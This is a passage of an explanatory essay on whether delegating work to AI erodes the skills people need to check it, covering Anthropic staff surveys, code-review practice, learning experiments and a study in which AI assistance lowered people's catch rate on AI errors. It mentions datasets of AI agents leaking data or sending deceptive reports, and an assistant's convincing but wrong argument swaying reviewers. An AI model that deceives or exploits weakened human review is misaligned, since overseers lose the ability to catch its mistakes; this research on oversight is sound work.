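Their argument is about the limits of human judgment even when nobody has lost any skill. The physicists who believed in the aether, for example, were practicing experts. The two Anthropic experiments did not measure skill loss either. The researchers did not test how well they could spot flawed work before and after they handed experiments to agents, or compare themselves with colleagues who had kept doing the work by hand.

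The two problems could add up. People already judge fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks less reliably, so deskilling would probably do more damage to the checks they still make well, such as noticing that the teacher contributed nothing to a high score on a maths task.

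## What Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported about their own skills

In the year before those experiments, some of Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported getting less practice at the skills they used to check Claude's work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 people and interviewed 53 of them in August 2025. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August of that year, and published the findings that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. The most capable models available at the time of the survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, several generations behind today's.

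### How much work they handed over

On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They used it most to fix bugs (55% did so daily) and to understand existing code (42%). Both are ways programmers usually learn how a system works.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. On other tasks they used Claude for, they worked alongside it and checked its output, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences. Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. These averages suggest that about 16% of all work (27% of the 59% done with Claude) was new, and that Claude helped with another 43% that people would have done anyway. Claude therefore replaced practice in at most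 about 43% of the work, and probably in much less, since people still did parts of those tasks themselves.

The transcripts show people stepping in less often. The longest run of actions, such as file edits or commands, that Claude Code took without human input averaged 9.8 per session in February and 21.2 in August. Over the same period, the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session, while task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. People therefore had more to review each time they stepped in. The transcripts don't show how carefully people reviewed the work, because someone might send four short messages and then spend an hour reading the code.

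Staff consistently said they kept strategic thinking and design decisions for themselves. Yet planning and design grew from 1.0% to 9.9% of Claude Code use in those six months. These are shares of use, so staff may still have been doing as much planning themselves as before, but many interviewees expected to delegate more as models improved. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for mostly familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute, trusting that the app had compared every option. If people come to delegate planning in the same way, they won't reliably be left with the harder parts of research to practise on.

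### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude effectively requires supervising it, but supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on AI too much. Bainbridge had made much the same argument about plant operators. One interviewee worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely for important tasks.

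A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a very talented junior engineer might have. Only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. The example supports the claim that judging work takes skill, but it doesn't show how quickly the engineer would lose that skill without practice.

Staff limited the problem by preferring to give Claude tasks whose results they could check easily, or throwaway code whose quality mattered little. Reviewing code can also be practice. One person estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it, so they were probably reviewing far more code than before. The paradox is a serious problem only if reviewing alone does not maintain the skill, and Anthropic's study did not examine whether it does.

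### Learning that came from doing the work by hand

The interviewees were most specific about what they used to learn by accident. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, and gradually learns how the whole system works. One interviewee said this happened much less now because Claude goes straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them instantly when talking with teammates, but now had to ask AI.

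Claude saves time by cutting out these detours, so engineers can't easily keep what they learn from them without giving up some of the time saved. Losing that learning could make them worse at reviewing code, since someone who knows the surrounding code is more likely to notice that a change will break something elsewhere. Alignment researchers may learn similarly from the model responses they read while tracing an odd result by hand.

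The risk is greater for newcomers, who may never develop the skill in the first place. One senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had developed by doing software engineering "the hard way". They said that earlier in their career, it would have taken deliberate effort to keep learning instead of blindly accepting the model's output. This worry about never-skilling is similar to Bainbridge's about later plant operators.

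Claude had also become the first place many people took their questions. One employee sent 80–90% of theirs to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often, but said the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their teams worked together. Still, a junior's question can show a senior colleague what the junior has misunderstood, and the senior may point out something the junior didn't know to ask about. Claude may do some of this too, but then the senior doesn't learn which juniors are ready to review work on their own.

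Some engineers occasionally did a task without AI, even when they knew Claude could handle it, to keep themselves sharp.

### No test of skill

The accounts of skill loss come from Anthropic's interviews. Anthropic did not test whether anyone had become worse at writing or checking code, and its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, had no question about lost skills. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, who may have had stronger views than their colleagues, and did not report how many of them were concerned about losing skills.

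The usage figures are rough because respondents chose from bands 20 percentage points wide and had to remember how they had worked a year earlier. They gave their names to an employer that sells the product they were asked about, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Sixty-eight answered a post on internal message channels, and the other 64 answered direct messages, which had a 31% response rate. Anthropic warns that the results probably don't apply to other organisations, since its staff had early access to the latest tools. It did not report alignment researchers' survey answers separately.

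Anthropic cites research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. People could also overestimate or underestimate how much of their own skill remains. Self-reports still influence safety decisions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Anthropic tested skill directly in a separate randomised trial of programmers.

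### Staff who were not worried

One engineer readily admitted to losing software skills but said they could come back if needed. That may be reasonable for writing code, since people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and a programmer who can no longer write something will notice right away. But a reviewer who has stopped spotting a certain kind of mistake may not find out until code that looked fine to them causes an incident.

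Another interviewee reported losing only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code "very well". But which skills are less important depends on the job. Schwartz needed to know how a plot should look to check Claude's physics. Anthropic's alignment and safety staff were delegating some of this visual work. Building interfaces, often to display their data, made up 7.5% of their Claude Code use, a higher share than for any other team.

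AI also helped people learn. One engineer said that it still made them think problems through, and that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning in some areas. Others took on work they would once have avoided. A backend engineer used Claude to build a complex user interface that they said they could not have built alone, and the result surprised the company's designers. Designers can judge much of an interface by looking at it and trying it out, but they and the engineer might both miss a security flaw in its code. People can therefore produce a wider range of work without becoming able to check all of it, and they may also lose depth in their own field.

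### Whether anyone will need to write code by hand again

The most sweeping reply came from an engineer who thought worries about getting rusty assumed that coding would someday go back to how it was before Claude 3.5. The engineer didn't believe it would. So far, events have supported that forecast. Fung (2026), who directs engineering for Claude Code, wrote in June in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that she could not recall seeing a code change made without Claude's help in the previous four months. Another employee, whom Anthropic quoted in *When AI builds itself*, had not written any code for about five months.

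But the forecast is about writing code, while the paradox of supervision is about checking it. If nobody writes code by hand again, people can manage without that skill, but they will still need to be able to check code unless it no longer needs checking or something else checks it well enough. The problem could even get worse if the forecast comes true, because today's reviewers learned partly by writing code, and their successors would have to learn some other way.

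How much harm this does depends on how closely the skill of judging programs is linked to the skill of writing them. Noticing that a program's tests leave out an important case takes more knowledge than seeing whether the program passes them. It is unclear how much of that knowledge a person could get from reading programs instead of writing them.

Some staff compared the change to earlier ones in programming, such as the move to higher-level languages, which automated the memory management that programmers once did by hand. One interviewee was glad to have learned the older techniques but no longer thought it important to use them. Another pointed out that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of memory handling because of that move.

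Most programmers can live with that loss because they rarely have to check how their code is translated into machine instructions. The compiler that does this follows fixed rules, and specialists have tested it extensively. Claude starts from a request in ordinary English, which may be ambiguous, and can produce code that runs but does the wrong thing. The comparison will become stronger if AI agents become as dependable as compilers, which years of testing and use could show for ordinary software. Alignment researchers are still trying to find out how dependable the AI is, so they can't assume that it is and stop learning how to check its work.

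### How Anthropic checked Claude's work in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. The share had been below 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report on the same figures (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Claude did not yet do any of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude models rated a list of tasks drawn from the company's internal records, so the results are not directly comparable with the staff estimates of 2025.

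As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. The Claude Code team responded by looking for the least human review time that would not increase incidents or "reverts", meaning changes that engineers later undo (Wang, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026). On most changes, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the human reviewer skims for obvious problems and poor design, and assumes that the automated checks have established that the code works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Engineers in the 2025 interviews had described building such a model as one of the benefits of debugging by hand, though perhaps nobody ever has a complete one in a large project.

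*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that between June and September the team's merged changes more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to revert fell by over 40%. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would have risen by 20%. Engineers can only revert mistakes that somebody notices, so the share could fall because the code improved or because people missed more. Users of ordinary software will report many of the faults that reviewers miss, but a flaw in a test for scheming might never cause a visible incident.

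paddo's main objection is that every automated reviewer in the process is Claude, so the reviewers may share the author's blind spots. In paddo's own records, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one developer's logs, and the rate would be unusually high if the developer sought second opinions mainly on risky changes.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that people still review regulated and critical code, as well as a sample of automated approvals weighted towards riskier changes. To decide whether to trust a new AI reviewer, Anthropic at first lets it only post comments for people to approve, and the security team inserts malicious changes to see whether it catches them. Clinton does not describe a similar test for the human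 reviewers.

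## Programmers who learned a new library with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested the skills of programmers from outside Anthropic, whereas Anthropic's 2025 survey recorded what its staff believed about their own skills. In the study, 52 people learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then all took a quiz without it. Those who had used the assistant understood less of what they had just done. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.

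The trial concerns never-skilling, because no participant had used the tool before and so none had any skill with it to lose. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces the term to the physicians Berzin and Topol, who introduced it together with deskilling and "mis-skilling", which means learning a wrong way to do something by accepting a machine's mistakes.

### How the experiment worked

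The library was Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing asynchronous programs in the programming language Python. Such programs can work on one job while another is waiting, for instance for data from a server. Trio is less well known than the usual Python library for this and has its own concepts, so knowing Python well is not enough to use it.

Shen and Tamkin recruited participants through a crowd-work platform and paid each a flat $150. All had more than a year of Python experience, used Python at least weekly, had tried AI coding assistants and had never used Trio. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

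After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but asked them to work as fast as they could.

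It was hard to keep the comparison group away from AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. The researchers switched to another platform and checked screen recordings.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points. Participants had to find and diagnose errors, work out what a piece of code did, and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. They didn't test code writing, since a programmer can fix a syntax error with a quick search. They registered the study design and the marking scheme before they began.

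### What the participants learned

People who coded by hand averaged 67% on the quiz, compared with 50% for people who used the assistant. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average assistant user did worse than about three-quarters of those who coded by hand. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because Shen and Tamkin put the gap at 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which is 15%, but report it as 17%.

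The assistant saved little time. Its users took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for those who coded by hand, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some users spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But it did help people finish. Four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with it did.

The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people without the assistant ran into more errors, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own. They learned how Trio works from some of these errors. For example, Python gives a warning when a program starts an asynchronous function and never waits for its result, and a programmer has to understand how such functions run to see what went wrong. Anthropic's engineers said they were losing this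 kind of accidental learning. The breakdown by question type is weaker evidence than the overall result, because the researchers had not planned it and the 14 questions include only a few of each type.

The groups were slightly unequal at the start. Six of the people who coded by hand had answered all five questions correctly on an earlier test of asynchronous programming, compared with three of those who used the assistant. But adjusting for speed in the warm-up task barely changed the result.

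Participants who had the assistant rated their own learning lower than those without it rated theirs. A few wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they gave these answers just after a quiz that had exposed the gaps, so they might not have noticed them in ordinary work.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups by how they had worked with it.

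| Pattern | What the participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Code, then questions | Had the AI write code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
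| Code with explanations | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual questions | Asked only about ideas, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The last three patterns preserved learning. The twelve people who used them averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no assistant. The other twelve averaged 33%.

Effort alone doesn't account for the difference. The people who kept asking the AI to debug their code took the longest and learned the least. Nine participants typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, and they scored no better. The two people who scored highest started out much like those who delegated everything, by taking the AI's code, but then they asked questions about it to try to understand it.

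But participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already partly understood asynchronous programming would find it easier to ask a good conceptual question, and would probably have done better on the quiz anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the researchers sorted the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring based on the results, so the contrast might be weaker in a new sample. Anthropic does not claim that the patterns caused the scores.

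### How much one short session can show

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Goedecke considers it obvious that programmers learn less when they hand a whole problem to a model. His complaint is mainly about speed. He calculates that the AI group was 25% faster after leaving out the people who spent their time retyping the AI's code, and he finds it odd that the researchers used GPT-4o, which was already old. A stronger model would probably have saved more time, but it is less clear that it would have taught people more, since GPT-4o could already write the whole solution and spare them the errors.

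Goedecke also argues that if programmers using AI learned only 75% as much from each task, they would still learn as much overall by finishing a third more tasks. The people in the trial fell far short of that increase, but someone running several agents today might finish many times as many tasks. The argument holds only if every extra task teaches something new, and a person who delegates ten tasks may learn the same superficial things ten times. Goedecke himself suspects that nothing really replaces working through a codebase by hand.

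He adds that companies pay engineers to deliver working code, and that engineers may have to set aside time to study it, as doctors do for professional training. The tension is sharper for alignment researchers, because judging results is a large part of their job.

Tom Smykowski, a programmer quoted by InfoQ (2026), objects that Shen and Tamkin's trial measured how people learn something new and is weak evidence about programming ability in general. He is right that it does not show anyone losing a skill, but experienced people often have to learn new things too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a doctor with long general experience may still lack a mental picture of one particular condition. In the trial, people who coded by hand scored higher than those who used AI at every level of programming experience. A senior alignment researcher is likewise a beginner with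 each new training method, and could fail to learn it properly by relying on AI, just as a junior one could.

The results are harder to extend from an hour with a chat assistant to months of work with agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more damage, because people take even less part in the work and no longer have to think through each question. But their participants had no use for Trio after the session, whereas an engineer who maintains a program will come back to it and may get better at learning from AI with practice. The quiz also came only minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what people would have remembered later.

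Some evidence suggests that such deficits last. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment by Barcaui with 120 students. On a surprise test 45 days later, students who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

### Giving up sooner

People who have used AI may also do worse without it because they try less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes, with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of the session, and in the fraction experiments the researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions. The researchers then removed it without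 warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or answering incorrectly.

| Experiment (people analysed) | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
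| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The effect measured in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass that check by copying its answers. In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping could have been chance (p = 0.24).

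Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so this is not deskilling. People without the assistant had just practised on a dozen similar problems, which many of the others had not really done, and may also have been more willing to keep going. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels more laborious. They tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

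If this reduced persistence lasts, it could affect how well people check research. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the central formula in Claude's physics paper was wrong. A reviewer who is less inclined to persist might suspect such an error but not confirm it, or might accept the AI's first explanation.

In the second fraction experiment, as in Shen and Tamkin's, results varied with how people used the assistant. About 61% of the people who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had no AI. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the hint-seekers were better at fractions to begin with. But people again chose how to use the assistant, so the hint-seekers may have been more motivated.

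### Assistants that hold back the answer

Researchers have to assign the kind of help themselves to find out whether it matters. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with high-school mathematics students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to Tech & Learning, nearly a thousand students in Turkey took part, in three groups. One group had no AI. Another had a GPT-4 tutor that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give the answer. The third had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to help students find the answer without giving it away.

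The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48% and the guided one by 127%. The students then took an exam without AI. PsyPost reports that, compared with students who had never had a tutor, those who had used the ordinary one scored 17% lower and those who had used the guided one scored about the same. Bastani and colleagues think that students with the ordinary tutor used it as a crutch.

The researchers decided who got which tutor, so students' own habits can't explain this result. It is the best evidence here that the design of the help affects learning. However, Fan cautions that failing to detect a loss in the guided group does not prove there was none. The guided tutor also didn't improve students' exam performance, even though their practice scores had more than doubled. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups with AI were well ahead.

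Alsaiari and colleagues compared kinds of AI feedback on students' work in a semester-long trial with 329 students, which Fan also reviews. Students who were only prompted to reflect were less likely to revise their work than those who were told what to change, and a mixture of the two worked best. Beginners may not know what to do with a question that an expert would find helpful.

AI can also let the learner do the whole task and comment afterwards. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. According to Fan, the participants improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

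### People who kept what they gained

The strongest workplace example comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied staff who answered customers' chats with an AI assistant, and found that the assistant raised productivity most among novices and less skilled workers. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, reports that during outages, staff who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they got it.

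That is the opposite of what happened to the students with the ordinary maths tutor. The support staff may have learned good answers from the assistant by using them, since they see similar problems repeatedly and customers' replies soon show whether an answer worked. But the result concerns speed, and people also get faster at a job with practice. It doesn't show whether the staff could have recognised bad advice from the assistant.

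Fan describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant also raised test scores. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations on a supervised test taken without AI, and most of it remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used the assistant to produce text lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it.

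Prior knowledge may matter too. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues found that patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not, but junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average. These juniors had more good scores and more poor ones than the comparison group. Autor and colleagues think that AI helped some juniors learn faster and did the work for others. If so, an average effect of zero can hide harm to some beginners.

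### Competitive programmers who practised with AI

Yao's own study covers 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete for a rating similar to those in chess. Yao distinguishes people who use AI for hints and checks while still making an effort from people who let it replace the practice, though both can submit the same correct program.

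The site does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for indirect signs: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao then compared ordinary users with those who had reached the finals of two international programming contests. Finalists get in through qualifying rounds and compete in person without AI.

Among ordinary users, those whose practice looked more like AI use improved less. Users one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of about 300 points across all users. There was no clear relationship among the finalists. The contrast between the two groups was largest for people who started competing after AI coding tools arrived, and close to zero for those who started well before.

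The relationship was reversed in the finals of the university contest. Among people who had started in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved about 0.16 more problems, against an average of 4.8. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds had removed people who let AI replace practice, leaving those who used it to practise better.

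The explanation fits the experiments, but it rests on a measure that may not capture AI use. At the same stage of their careers, people who had joined before either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT existed solved as many problems at the first attempt as those who joined later. When Yao compared the newest users with the oldest, the difference in first-attempt success was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have helped less than on easy ones. Practice habits may also have been changing for other reasons, and the finalists may differ in their coaching or motivation. If the measure does capture AI use, AI reduced ordinary users' improvement by a modest 6% or so on average, though some could again have lost much more.

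### What decides whether the help teaches

The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that people learn when they still do the thinking the task was meant to teach. It accounts for the maths tutors, the people who asked about Trio's concepts and those who asked for hints with fractions. It also fits research by Gaessler and Piezunka, cited by Yao, in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, but players still had to choose their own moves.

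No experiment has yet isolated this cause. Fan points out that researchers have randomly assigned the kind of assistant people get, but not how much of the thinking they do themselves. The kind of assistant doesn't determine this, because a student can ignore a hint and wait for the next one, and someone who gets a full answer can study it to see why it works.

Feedback and incentives probably matter too. The support staff found out quickly whether an answer had worked. The programming finalists knew they would have to perform without AI, so they had a reason to keep practising. Shen and Tamkin's participants had been told to hurry, which made delegation more attractive, as deadlines do at work.

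### Newcomers to alignment research

A newcomer who gives an agent an alignment experiment and gets back a finished analysis is in much the same position as the people who had AI write all their Trio code. The newcomer would see the result but not the failed runs and puzzling outputs that came before it. Judging by the quiz, the ability to spot faults may suffer most, and reviewers need it to notice when a model's good score comes from a leaked file name or a flaw in the test.

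Newcomers could avoid some of this by predicting a result before looking at it, or by questioning the agent until they could explain the method themselves. But this would usually go against their short-term interests, because a junior researcher who delegates everything may finish more experiments than one who stops to understand each of them. A supervisor who counts finished experiments would then wrongly favour the one who delegates. The supervisor would need something like an occasional unassisted test to learn what each of them could do alone.

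Asking the AI for explanations is also riskier in alignment research than it was in these experiments. GPT-4o could produce correct Trio code, and GPT-5 was given the solutions to the fraction problems. Someone learning to judge whether an honesty test measures honesty can't count on the AI being right. If the AI explains the test wrongly but convincingly, a newcomer who studies the explanation carefully may learn the mistake along with the method, and later miss it in other people's work.

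## People who checked AI output with and without an AI assistant

Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people check AI's work, might make up for skill reviewers have lost. For example, one model might criticise another's answer or split a hard question into parts that a person can check.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two kinds of help on tasks that resemble AI oversight. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Overall, people who had help were right about as often as people who didn't. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people who had help were right much less often than those without it.

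### The questions and the answer keys

The questions came from eight datasets covering six domains.

| Dataset | Questions | What people had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 1,227 | Which of four answers to a question about a culture are true |
| Attune | 800 | Which of two chatbot replies the original user preferred |
| SafeAgent | 640 | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse |
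| Liar's Bench | 464 | Whether an AI's final message is deceptive |
| BBEH-Safety | 300 | The answers to reasoning puzzles |
| FACTS | 300 | The answers to factual questions that call for a search |
| Diff-Aware | 120 | When it is right to treat groups of people differently |
| SHADE-Arena | 106 | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously during a long task |

The researchers accepted a dataset only if experts or a curated answer key supported its answers and at least 90% of those answers were correct. They also left out datasets that were too easy for their screening model, since people can't correct an AI that makes no mistakes. Some answer keys still contain errors. In one SHADE-Arena transcript, people with AI help seemed to have wrongly accepted the AI's verdict that an agent was suspicious, but the agent had leaked data.

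The participants were crowd workers, not alignment researchers. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's. The researchers also had AI models answer the same questions alone. The catch rate here is the share of questions the AI got wrong on its own that the group got right. It measures reviewing only indirectly, because people without help never saw an AI answer to accept or reject.

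### What the two kinds of help did

In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave people up to three possible answers, each with a short argument. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid how confident Sonnet was in each, hoping that people would notice when its top answer was wrong. In the other condition, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. People could edit its answers and answered the remaining questions themselves. Gemini then combined all the answers into a final one for them to review.

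| | No help | Sonnet's suggested answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Catch rate on Sonnet's errors | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Catch rate on Gemini's errors | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

Illingworth's newsletter article *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (2026) gives all three accuracy figures but only one drop in the catch rate, from 36.7% to 20.6%. That drop occurred with Sonnet's suggestions, which slightly lowered accuracy. But the catch rate fell almost as far with Gemini's method, which raised accuracy.

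The results varied widely between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy on Diff-Aware by more than 30 percentage points, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on FACTS. The assistants could not search the web, which probably made their suggestions on FACTS worse.

### How accuracy can stay level while the catch rate falls

Overall accuracy combines two kinds of question. If the AI is right on a share p of the questions, and people are right on a share a of those and a share c of the others, then

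accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c.

The catch rate is c. Working alone, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so out of every 1,000 it got 653 right and 347 wrong. The published figures then give these results:

| Out of 1,000 questions | People right, no help | People right, with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653) | 498 (76.3%) | 546 (83.6%) |
| Sonnet wrong (347) | 127 (36.7%) | 71 (20.6%) |
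| All | 625 (62.5%) | 617 (61.7%) |

With Sonnet's suggestions, people gave 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong. These changes nearly cancel out, but people failed to correct 276 of Sonnet's errors, up from 220 without the suggestions. With Gemini's method, people gained about 73 right answers and lost about 53, so their accuracy rose by two percentage points.

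The problem would be harder to notice with a more accurate AI. If Sonnet had been right 90% of the time and its help had changed a and c by the same amounts, overall accuracy would have risen by about five points, but people would still have caught a much smaller share of its errors. An alignment team that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the help was working. The team would need cases where it already knew the AI was wrong, such as planted errors, to see that people were catching fewer mistakes.

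### Why people went along with the AI

The pattern looks like automation bias. Two of the tasks, Liar's Bench and Attune, had only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. When Sonnet favoured the wrong answer but also listed the right one, people who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune.

One Liar's Bench question concerned an AI trading agent that had bought shares after tips from an insider. Its report to its manager mentioned the tips, so the answer key classed the report as not deceptive, and all three people who worked alone gave the same answer. Sonnet generated an argument that the report hid the real reason for the trade. All three people who read this argument called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than those who worked alone.

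Spending more time did not always help people choose correctly. In an Attune question about writing for streaming services, nearly all the answers supplied with Gemini's smaller questions favoured the wrong reply. The three people who were given these spent between one and six minutes on them, and all three chose the wrong reply. People without help spent less than a minute and a half on the question. On CulturalBench, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

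Effort probably plays a part too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. People corrected fewer wrong labels when corrections took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer.

Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures may not match those in ordinary practice, because the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build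 trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. But the experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions much better, so delegation could make automation bias worse if it leaves reviewers with less experience.

### An immediate effect, separate from skill loss

The radiologists were studied while they had AI help, and they did not lose their ability to read mammograms from one image to the next. Shi and colleagues also measured what people did with help, not what they could do afterwards without it, so the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% does not measure deskilling.

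The study is also weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. On SafeAgent, people recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's method. But only 11 people made all the unaided judgments on that dataset, about 175 each, while the 43 people who used Gemini's method made about 45 each, so the unaided group's extra practice could explain some of the difference. Still, the catch rate fell with both assistants, and the radiologists showed the same pattern in a more tightly controlled study.

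An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall. People saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second rise could have been due to chance. Perhaps a model's arguments for wrong answers are less convincing when its confidence is low. If so, the danger is greatest when the AI has high confidence in a wrong answer.

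### What people and AI could gain from each other

Without help, people were about as accurate as Sonnet but made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

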